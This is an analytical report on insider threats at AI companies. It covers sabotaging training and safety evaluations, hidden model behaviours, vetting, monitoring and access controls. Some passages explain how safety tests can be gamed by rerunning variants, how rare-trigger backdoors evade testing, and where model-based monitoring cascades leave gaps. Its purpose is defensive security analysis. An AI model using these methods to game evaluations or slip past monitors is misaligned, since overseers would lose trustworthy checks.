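DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access. Tighter controls are probably a good idea in general, but OpenAI had already barred Alfozan from the room involved. If he did what prosecutors allege, the company's rule was sensible, but it had too few ways to notice someone breaking it.

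### Sabotage of training and safety research

A saboteur must be able to change something that a training run or experiment depends on, and many researchers can do that as part of their jobs. Saboteurs are hard to catch mainly because research often fails for innocent reasons.

Suppose an insider makes a change that lowers a model's score on some test by two points, while the scores of otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need this many runs with the change, and as many without it:

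n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 35

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the change. A company can run 70 small experiments, but it can't train its largest model 70 times. For that model, it would have to find the change by reading the code or checking the data, without knowing from the result that anything was wrong.

Automation helps both insiders who sabotage research and the companies trying to catch them. An insider with agents could tamper with many projects in slightly different ways, and each change would be one of the very many that agents make every day. But the company can have agents repeat experiments that no person would have time to repeat, which makes crude sabotage easier to find.

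The best-known accusation of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project in its commercial technology team. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the attack affected some 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that these figures were greatly exaggerated and that its commercial products and main language models were unharmed. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility. Chinese press reports attributed the incident to a grievance over how his team allocated computing resources.

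Almost everything public about this case comes from ByteDance, which had reason to play down the damage, or from anonymous posters, who may have had reason to exaggerate it. ByteDance's belief that an intern was able to disrupt its training is still useful evidence, because an intern would normally have little authority and few permissions. If the reported motive is right, the case was a quarrel between colleagues rather than an attack by a competitor or a state.

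An insider could do more harm with less effort by interfering with safety research. Safety tests influence whether a company releases a model or lets its staff use it, so a person who wants an early launch, or is tired of delays, may want a particular result. They could get it without changing the model, by weakening the test or by running several versions and reporting the most reassuring one.

Agents make that second method much less work. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, 20 versions have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false pass, assuming their errors are independent. Preparing 20 versions might once have taken a team several weeks, and some of its members would have wondered why the other 19 results were missing. A single researcher with agents could now do it in a day or two. A record of every test run that the researcher can't edit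 would expose the selective reporting. An outside evaluator who repeated the test might also expose it, but companies don't always give evaluators enough access to do so.

### Hidden changes to a model's behaviour

Instead of sabotaging a model or an experiment, an insider might want a model that works well and also serves them. Such a model might leave weaknesses in code it writes for certain customers or favour one person's instructions. Forethought calls the most extreme version a secret loyalty.

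xAI has had two small cases of staff changing a model's behaviour without permission. In February 2025, users found that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change and had got around its review process, but did not name the person.

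Both changes were to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The prompt is written in plain language, so the company could read the changes and reverse them quickly once users complained. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so if an insider trains an unwanted behaviour into them, the company has to provoke the behaviour or find the data that caused it.

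A behaviour that an insider has hidden in a model can be very difficult to provoke if it appears only in rare circumstances. If one in ten million ordinary requests triggers it, a million randomly chosen tests have less than a 10% chance of triggering it even once. Testers can do much better if they have some idea of what an insider might want, since they can concentrate on the relevant situations. They can also study the model's internal workings or audit its training data, though an insider who helped prepare that data may know where auditors are likely to look.

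Automation makes insider tampering more dangerous because models now help to build their successors. If an insider plants a hidden behaviour in a model that writes training code and generates training data, it could also influence the next model without any further action by the insider, who may have left the company by then.

### Private use of internal models

An employee can use an internal model for private ends without stealing or breaking anything. They need only an account and some compute, which most research staff already have. They might look for software flaws to exploit, trade on what they learn, or develop a product for a company they secretly plan to start.

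Automation mainly changes the scale of this harm. Ten years ago, an employee who misused a work computer had to do the work themselves. An employee with access to a strong internal model can have the model do the work, and is limited mainly by how much compute they can use without being noticed.

Usage logs should make private use the easiest harm in the table to investigate, but noticing it is harder. Searching for software flaws is normal work for a security researcher, and a private machine learning project may look just like an authorised one. Somebody has to compare an employee's requests with what their job requires, which is difficult when researchers choose many of their own projects.

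Access can also spread beyond the people a company meant to trust, as the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos through a contractor showed. None of the cases described here involves an insider who used automated research agents to cause harm. The closest is the alleged questioning of OpenAI's productivity agent, which, if the prosecutors are right, gave only the kind of help a receptionist might have given.

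### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The public hears about an insider only if the company notices an incident, identifies the person, and then goes to the police, sues, or admits the problem in public. Many companies would rather dismiss the person quietly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company notices 30% of incidents, identifies the person in half of those, and makes 30% of those identified cases public. The public would then hear of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 4.5%, of incidents. After 15 incidents, there would still be about an even chance that it had heard of none.

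The chance that an insider's act becomes public also depends on the kind of harm. An investigator can show a jury copied files or a hidden recorder, but a subtly corrupted experiment may look like bad luck. If insiders committed equal numbers of thefts and acts of quiet sabotage, and 20% of the thefts but only 2% of the sabotage became public, the public would hear of ten thefts for every act of sabotage. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from public cases that companies should worry mostly about theft.

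These cases are a skewed sample of insiders. Ding had copied files undetected for a year before he uploaded more from China, and the xAI employees made changes that millions of people could see. More careful insiders would have been harder to catch. Prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue, and the FBI's director described protecting American AI as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, so cases with a foreign connection are likely to be overrepresented. If a company responded by suspecting its foreign staff and trusting everyone else, it would be basing that decision as much on the government's priorities as on how insiders behave.

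The public record also overstates insider wrongdoing in some ways. Accusations become public long before anyone proves them, and companies in a lawsuit have reasons to exaggerate. Of the cases described here, only Ding's has ended in a criminal conviction. Anyone counting incidents from headlines would include xAI's failed claims against OpenAI and treat ByteDance's account of its intern as settled fact.

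The lack of a public case involving research agents is particularly weak evidence that no insider has misused them. Agents began to lead a substantial share of research and development at Anthropic only during 2026. Google took 19 months to notice what Ding was doing, and the government took about two more years to convict him. If an insider had started misusing research agents in August 2026 and stayed hidden as long as Ding did, the company would find out in March 2028.

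## How organisations judge whom to trust

A company that gives only 50 people access to its most capable models has to decide whom to trust. Martin and Mercer describe a widely accepted model in which a trustworthy person has benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Interviewers can judge competence fairly well, and former employers can say whether someone was reliable. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so vetting relies heavily on checking for circumstances that could turn a person against their employer, such as large debts or relatives living under a hostile government.

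Martin and Mercer also caution that only limited evidence supports many established practices in personnel security. They consider the field immature and somewhat neglected compared with cybersecurity.

### Background checks and clearances

Most technology companies pay for a commercial background check before a new employee starts. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that such checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. A check can expose an applicant who invented a job or has a fraud conviction, but a foreign agent with a real degree and a clean record would pass.

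A background check may not establish who the applicant is. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had used a stolen American identity, so the background check came back clean, and he also passed four video interviews. The company caught him because he began loading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived.

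A government security clearance involves a much deeper investigation. In the United States, an agency or a contractor with classified work must first sponsor the applicant. The applicant then fills in a form of more than a hundred pages about where they have lived, whom they know abroad, what they owe and which drugs they have taken. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for the higher levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies add a polygraph test. An official weighs the findings under 13 published guidelines and decides whether the person seems reliable and hard to coerce.

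| | Typical commercial check | US security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record and past jobs | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Finances | Sometimes a credit report | Debts, bankruptcies and unexplained wealth |
| Foreign contacts and travel | No | Yes |
| Drugs and alcohol | Sometimes a drug test | History of use and treatment |
| Interviews about character | Usually only referees the applicant chose | The applicant and, for higher levels, colleagues and neighbours |
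| Penalty for lying | Losing the job | Losing the job and possibly prosecution |
| Checks after hiring | Rare | For as long as the person holds the clearance |

The government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years, and those with secret clearances about every ten. Someone could run up large debts and start selling documents well before the next review. Agencies have been replacing this schedule with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and travel records and alert an official soon after something changes.

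The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely because of concerns about Chinese espionage. Companies can't vet people the way the government does, because they have no access to intelligence files and the law limits what they may ask. California lets employers look at credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, which would cover most AI researchers. Federal disability law restricts questions about an applicant's mental health.

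A company that did collect such material would also have to protect it. In 2015 the US government announced that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A file that lists every employee's debts, affairs and relatives abroad would be very useful to anyone who wanted to blackmail them.

### A proposal to adapt clearances to AI companies

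Gekker and colleagues, from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, propose that the government help AI companies vet staff who handle model weights, training data, code or sensitive research. One version would extend the existing clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles. The other would use selected parts of that process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. Each person's vetting level would determine which systems and weights they could access. The company would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

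With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, so the first variant would shut out many of the researchers whom companies most want to keep. The second variant could include them, but a check for foreign intelligence links is probably least informative about people who have spent most of their lives in countries whose records American investigators can't see.

The main argument for involving the government is that companies face intelligence services they can't investigate by themselves. An FBI warning about one applicant could be more useful than many commercial background checks. In June 2026 a presidential memo directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies may need to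 improve first, since former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

Gekker and colleagues list the proposal tenth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, which slightly overstates its support. It came eleventh on that measure, and they added it to the list after merging several similar items opened a place. It did not make the top ten for importance.

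Fourteen experts took part in the workshop that rated importance, and seven others estimated effort. The researchers combined the ratings with a count of existing projects:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Background checks scored 24.2 for importance and 0.48 overall. The top item, an online hub of security resources, scored 8.75 for importance but 2.29 overall, because its importance score was divided by a number about 13 times smaller. A rating of 4 out of 5 for importance counted as 10 points and a rating of 5 counted as 100, so an average of 24.2 means that between 16% and 31% of the raters gave background checks the top mark. The group of raters was small and disagreed more about this item than about most others, so its exact rank doesn't mean much.

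Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, make a company less attractive to talented people and create single points of failure. If only one engineer is cleared to restart a training run, the work stops when that engineer is ill.

They cite Section 1627 of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 as an example of how Congress could help. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the draft section as a set of procurement requirements for AI systems, meant to address insider threats and supply chain risks. The provision became law in December 2025 as US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and to make the contractors who build or host those systems follow it.

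The framework must cover insider threats, but the text refers to the department's own workforce. It creates no clearances for AI companies' staff and does not apply to companies without a defence contract. However, its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, so the department could require some vetting of contractors' staff. It would have to weigh any such requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

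None of this has a deadline. The section required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, according to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A comparable set of cybersecurity rules for defence contractors began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalise. For the next few years, AI companies that want government-grade vetting will probably have to arrange most of it themselves.

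### Continuous monitoring

Continuous vetting searches records about a person's life, while continuous monitoring looks at what they do at work. The usual monitoring tools log which files someone opens, when and where they log in, what they copy and which doors they open with their badge. Software estimates what is normal for each person and for others in the same role, then scores departures from it. If an engineer who has never touched the billing system downloads 3,000 of its records at two in the morning, an analyst gets an alert.

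These tools work badly when normal behaviour keeps changing, as it does for staff who use agents. Tools that attribute all of the agents' activity to the employee will flag nearly everybody, while an insider can easily hide misconduct from tools that ignore the agents.

Language models can help by reading the employee's instructions to the agents alongside the project description and assessing whether the request makes sense for that job. Having the strongest model read everything would be expensive, so a company might have a small model score every session, pass the most suspicious 1% to a stronger model, and show a person the worst 1% of those. If staff and their agents produce 100,000 sessions a day, the stronger model reads 1,000 and people read ten. The weak point is the small model, because neither the stronger model nor a person checks the 99,000 sessions it lets through. Reading a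 random sample of them would give the company some idea of what the small model misses.

AI is also useful after a company discovers a problem, as it was after OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room. Noticing a problem is harder, and people still do some of that work. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that some staff were already raising concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A company that buys monitoring software but ignores such warnings wastes a cheaper source of information.

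Organisations also need to monitor the people who run the monitoring. In May 2025 the Justice Department charged an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division with trying to pass classified information to a foreign government. Monitoring may also make staff resentful, and so perhaps less loyal.

These systems are hard to evaluate because companies don't publish their employees' logs. Many researchers use synthetic data from Carnegie Mellon University instead. One popular version simulates 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious. A detector that looks very good when 7% of staff are malicious can be nearly useless when the true figure is 0.1%.

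### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, and five of them are insiders who mean harm. It has a test that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be impressive for any method of predicting human behaviour. The test flags four of the five insiders. It also flags 5% of the other 4,995 people, or about 250. The chance that a flagged person is really an insider is

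4 ÷ (4 + 250) ≈ 1.6%

The next table shows how this changes with better tests.

| Test | Insiders flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of flagged people who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Two tests in a row, each like the first | 3.2 | 12.5 | 20% |

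Catching every insider barely improves the last column, while cutting false alarms improves it a lot. The bottom row shows an easy way to cut false alarms only if the two tests' errors are independent. Real tests would probably flag the same behaviour. Someone who works odd hours, travels abroad often and has just changed projects might fail both for innocent reasons.

Continuous monitoring adds another difficulty because it repeats the test. If it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent staff each month, and the errors were independent, 46% of innocent staff would get at least one false alarm within a year. To keep that figure at 5% while checking everyone each working day, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 4,900 per check, which would still produce one false alarm a day.

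Whether this is tolerable depends on what the company does about the people flagged. If an analyst spends two hours on each of the 254, the company pays for about 500 hours of work and has a good chance of finding four insiders, which is well worth the money. If it suspends all of them, it punishes 250 innocent people. A flag raises the chance that someone is an insider from 0.1% to 1.6%, which is enough to justify a closer look but far too little to justify firing them.

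Limiting access to a small group makes it practical to investigate everyone the test flags. Among 50 people with the same 0.1% rate of betrayal, the test would wrongly flag two or three, and the company could investigate each of them thoroughly. But most likely none of the 50 would betray the company, and investigators who have seen only false alarms for ten years may not take the next alarm seriously.

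### Polygraphs and the record of clearances

The polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions, is probably the most thoroughly studied screening test. A US National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), after the Department of Energy had begun testing staff at nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee found 57 studies usable for estimating accuracy. Most concerned specific incidents, such as whether a volunteer had committed a mock theft, and in these the polygraph did much better than chance but made many mistakes. The committee expected the test to be less accurate in security screening, where examiners ask vaguer questions about acts that may never have happened.

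The committee then worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, assuming that the polygraph was more accurate than it thought likely in practice. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would fail too. If they raised it until only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test might still deter some people or prompt confessions, particularly from those who believe it works.

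Most AI companies couldn't use it anyway. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors.

Evidence on clearances as a whole is weaker and consists largely of well-known failures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and between them he paid cash for a $540,000 house, the kind of unexplained wealth investigators were supposed to look for. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 16 years out of political conviction. She also passed a polygraph, and because she took almost no money, a review of her finances would have revealed nothing.

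Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, got a top secret clearance even though his high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons. Supervisors later admonished him for looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, but he kept his access. In 2023 the FBI arrested him for posting classified documents online. An Air Force inquiry found that people in his unit had failed to report what they knew. Ames and Teixeira both showed warning signs after they were cleared, which suggests that the government had more trouble acting on visible signs than predicting betrayal.

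These cases don't show how much vetting helps. About four million Americans have clearances. A Defense Department research centre that collects espionage cases counted 209 American spies between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Known spying among cleared people is therefore extremely rare. Good vetting could explain that, but so could fear of a long prison sentence, or very few people being willing to spy under any system. To separate these explanations, a government would have to clear some of the people it meant to reject and see whether they spied, which no government is going to do.

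### Nationality and export rules

Employers also judge people by nationality, partly because US export rules force them to. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, and the company may need a licence. The rules go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. They treat US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like US citizens.

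In June 2026 the US government used export controls on AI models themselves. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive received on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic disabled both models for all customers rather than sort them by nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

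Anthropic understood that the government issued the order because it was worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. The company replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The order was not a response to an insider, and it probably covered foreign employees because export law classifies people by nationality, whatever the danger.

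*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Before the directive, letting someone use software over the internet had generally not counted as exporting it.

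Greenberg Traurig also warns that a deemed export could happen indirectly, if a foreign employee's request reaches a controlled model through an internal tool or an autonomous agent. This would be a serious complication for a company that automates its research, because its agents call models constantly and it would have to know which person each agent was working for and that person's nationality.

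On 26 June the government eased the restrictions, letting Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. It also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who objected that political appointees were deciding who got access without any law or process. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

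Anthropic did not explain in its statement how its foreign staff were supposed to work in the meantime. Some of them may well have helped build the two models. At a company where AI writes most of the code, an engineer who can't use the best model is at a large disadvantage to colleagues who can.

### Should nationality count?

A permanent rule like the June directive would affect a large part of the field. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so the share of foreign nationals is lower than these figures suggest. According to the National Science Foundation, more than half of the computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates in the United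 States were born abroad.

An employer that tries to reduce its risk by turning away foreigners may well break the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids companies with 15 or more employees to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids them to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It makes exceptions for jobs where another law or a government contract requires citizenship. People on temporary work visas have weaker protection, because only the rule on national origin covers them.

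Export controls do not give employers a general excuse to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had made permanent residents show foreign passports before starting work, as part of its export compliance process. The same year, the department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs, but it dropped the case in 2025.

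The argument for considering nationality is mostly about leverage. A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its control, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Defense Department's espionage research also found that Americans who spied after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to have foreign attachments. Gekker and colleagues cite the case of Ding, the Google engineer, as one reason to think ordinary checks are not enough.

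Even if all of this is true, nationality could still be a poor test. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example are citizens of a country with an aggressive intelligence service, and that each is five times as likely as other staff to be an insider. Excluding all 1,000 would remove, on average, 2.8 of the five insiders (56%) along with 997 innocent people (20% of all innocent staff). This is much worse than the test that produced 250 false alarms. The factor of five is invented, and nobody has published a reliable one. A hostile service could also adapt by recruiting among the remaining 4,000.

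Excluding someon​e can directly help a rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communist links. Five years later it let him leave for China, where he led the development of the country's ballistic missiles.

Asking about specific ties is fairer than asking about citizenship, and probably more informative. If two researchers are both Iranian citizens, but one has parents in Tehran and the other's whole family moved to Toronto thirty years ago, the first is much easier to threaten. An American-born colleague whose spouse has family in Tehran may be just as exposed. A company that asks everyone in a sensitive role the same questions would learn about all three, and could then help the people who are vulnerable, for instance by telling them whom to call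 if a stranger mentions their relatives.

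## How access to models, weights and code is divided

Once a company has judged how far it trusts each employee, it has to turn those judgements into permissions on its computers. Most large organisations group people at the same trust level into a tier, which determines what they may use and what they may ask for. Least privilege narrows this further by giving people only the permissions their task requires, so an engineer who only needs to read a file can't change it. Need to know limits even highly trusted people to the information their work requires.

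### From request to removal

A hypothetical AI company has 2,000 staff and four assets to protect: the weights of an unreleased model, the code that trains it, use of the model, and unpublished research results. It puts 1,500 people in a general tier, 470 in a research tier and 30 in a tier of custodians, who run the machines that hold the weights.

| Asset | General staff | Research staff | Custodians |
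|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No access | Up to two weeks at a time, with two approvals | During a shift, with a colleague present |
| Training code | No access | Their own project's code | Only the code that guards the weights |
| Use of the model | After the company clears it for wider use | Yes, with logging | Only to test the system |
| Unpublished results | Summaries that managers share | Their own project's, others on request | No access |

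The custodians have passed the strictest vetting, but they see no research results because they don't need them to run the storage system. If each tier had all the access of the tier below, the same 30 people would hold the company's most dangerous permissions and its most valuable secrets.

Suppose Maya, a researcher, wants to find out how the unreleased model represents false statements internally. She can't learn this from ordinary use of the model, so she needs to work with the weights. The company classifies the weights as its most sensitive asset, along with compressed versions and copies saved partway through training, because any of them would be useful to a thief. Maya's role in the research tier lets her request access to the weights but doesn't grant it.

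Maya's request specifies one model, one purpose and two weeks of access. Two people have to agree to it. The head of her project confirms that the experiment needs the weights, and a custodian from outside the project checks that no safer method would work. Maya can then run her experiments in a room whose computers have no outside connection, but she can't alter the files or take a copy with her.

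While an employee uses the access she requested, the system records which files she opens and what she runs, in a log that neither she nor her approvers can edit. Someone on the security team later compares the log with her request. Without this check, the log would help only after the company suspected her.

Maya's permission expires after two weeks unless she renews it, which requires her to give a reason again. This is a good defence against privilege creep, because nobody has to remember to remove old permissions. If she moves to a product team, her research role ends the same day, along with everything it allowed her to request. If she leaves, the company has to close her accounts, cancel her badge and stop any agents still running on her instructions, because an agent with a valid credential could otherwise keep working for a former employee.

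### Limits by person, time and task

Maya's tier limits who has access, her expiry date limits how long she has it, and the isolated room limits what she can do with the weights. Each works best against a different kind of attacker.

Suppose that 100 of the 470 researchers need the weights for two weeks, twice a year. With permanent permissions, all 100 could reach the weights on any given day, but if permissions expire after each two-week period, an average of about eight can (100 × 4/52). An outsider who steals one of these researchers' passwords on a random day then has an 8% chance of getting one with active permission. Expiry hinders a malicious researcher much less, because they can wait until their next permission starts and may need only a few hours to copy the files, so the isolated room is the better defence against them.

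Two-person approval depends on the second person paying attention. If one of 20 approvers agrees to everything without reading it, an insider who can choose an approver will choose that one. If the system picks at random, the insider gets the careless approver 5% of the time, and otherwise has to show a strange request to someone who reads it. But overwork could make all 20 careless, as it may have done to the code reviewers whom He and colleagues studied.

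Automation also makes it easier to follow the rule without serving its purpose. If one employee's agent writes a request and another employee's agent approves it, the request has passed through two accounts, but perhaps no person has thought about it.

### RAND's case for a short list

An attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who can access the weights. From a rough average of its experts' opinions, RAND estimated that an attacker such as a crime syndicate or an industrial spy would have a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding through bribery, and the same chance through extortion. These estimates suggest that an AI company shouldn't count on every employee to resist bribery or extortion.

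RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Each full copy, such as one made to set up a new data centre, also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

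The experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts access to the "low tens" of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND proposes letting researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy its weights, which greatly reduces the risk of theft. This may require new tools, because popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internal workings gives its users the full weights.

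RAND suggests, among other measures, letting each researcher take out up to one gigabyte of output a month. It warns that a thief could store each weight less precisely, in four bits, and still have a decent model. This would shrink the two-terabyte, trillion-weight model in the earlier example to 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to take that out, but 50 researchers working together would need only ten months.

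RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the model's size per year. That is 20 gigabytes for this model, but 50 monthly allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year. A company that wanted to meet the 1% limit would have to make the allowances much smaller.

Research automation makes any such limit harder to work within. RAND pointed out that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or roughly eight megabytes in a month of working days. A one-gigabyte allowance is far more than a person could read in that time. But agents can read output much faster than the researcher they work for, and might use up the allowance in an afternoon.

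The higher levels ask for more from staff as well as from the computers:

| Level | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people who can reach weights or sensitive systems | The caps above, permissions that need renewal, and two-person approval for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | A stricter reliability programme for people with direct access to weights, and occasional integrity tests | No outside parties, and a delay of about 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights |
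| SL5 | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material | Nobody works with the system alone, and very little data leaves the isolated network |

RAND models the SL4 reliability programme on the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. A delay gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change, even if an attacker controls several employees' computers overnight. Under SL4, staff also report suspected wrongdoing by a senior official to someone outside the company, such as the FBI.

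SL4 would be hard to combine with research automation on Anthropic's current scale. It uses hardware to limit the total data leaving a protected site, to perhaps 5% of the model's size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 25 billion tokens of text. If one site served 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had at work in August 2026, each could send out about 2,300 tokens (1,700 words) a day. A company could get around this limit by running several sites or by letting agents work inside the protected area. RAND wants more research before anyone settles on a percentage.

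### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a service called AccessManager, which works much like the imaginary company's system. Staff request a role, and written policies determine who can approve it. Access to the storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. The research environment allows outgoing network traffic only to approved destinations.

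OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager. When someone searched for a resource, the model suggested a specific role that would give access to it, but people still made the decision. The suggestion was meant to keep people from requesting a broader role out of convenience.

The document doesn't state how many people could reach the weights, how long their permissions lasted or how often approvers refused a request. It also allows exceptions, which it describes as sometimes vital for research, if other controls compensate for them. RAND is stricter about the code that protects weights, and wants companies to ensure that nobody can bypass two-person approval for it. An insider who can fake an emergency could use the same exception that lets an engineer repair a training run at night.

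In a November 2026 Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It did not explain how it decides which projects qualify or who may see them.

Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on what its models can do. In May 2025 it said the security measures in its ASL-3 standard included two-party authorisation, limits on outgoing data, and control over the software on staff computers. It designed these measures to protect weights from non-state attackers.

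The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of the policy behind this standard. That version covered threats from ordinary employees and corporate espionage teams, but not from sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The post argues that the corporate espionage teams would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies also rent data centres to AI developers, so some of their staff may be insiders in practice even if an AI company doesn't list them as such.

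The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, requires protection against insider threats, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. The policy also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. It separates its recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own plans.

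Anthropic has also tried delaying internal access to a new model. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on that model, describes a 24-hour period during which Anthropic kept the first usable version out of internal tools that run agents while it checked for misaligned behaviour. The delay applied to nearly everyone, whatever their access tier. Such a delay protects the company from a misaligned model but does little against an employee willing to wait a day.

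Anthropic shares information more widely among its staff than a strict need-to-know rule would allow. It redacts parts of its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. Its technical staff can also read the passages redacted from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a public assessment of Mythos Preview. This access lets more people spot mistakes and object to them, but it also shows any malicious insider among them what defences to expect.

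Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 ranked its security levels partly by who could access a model's weights without another person's involvement. At one level, staff outside the core research team generally could not do this, and at the next level, no individual could. In February 2025 the company adopted RAND's scale of security levels (SLs) instead. The company recommended roughly SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams.

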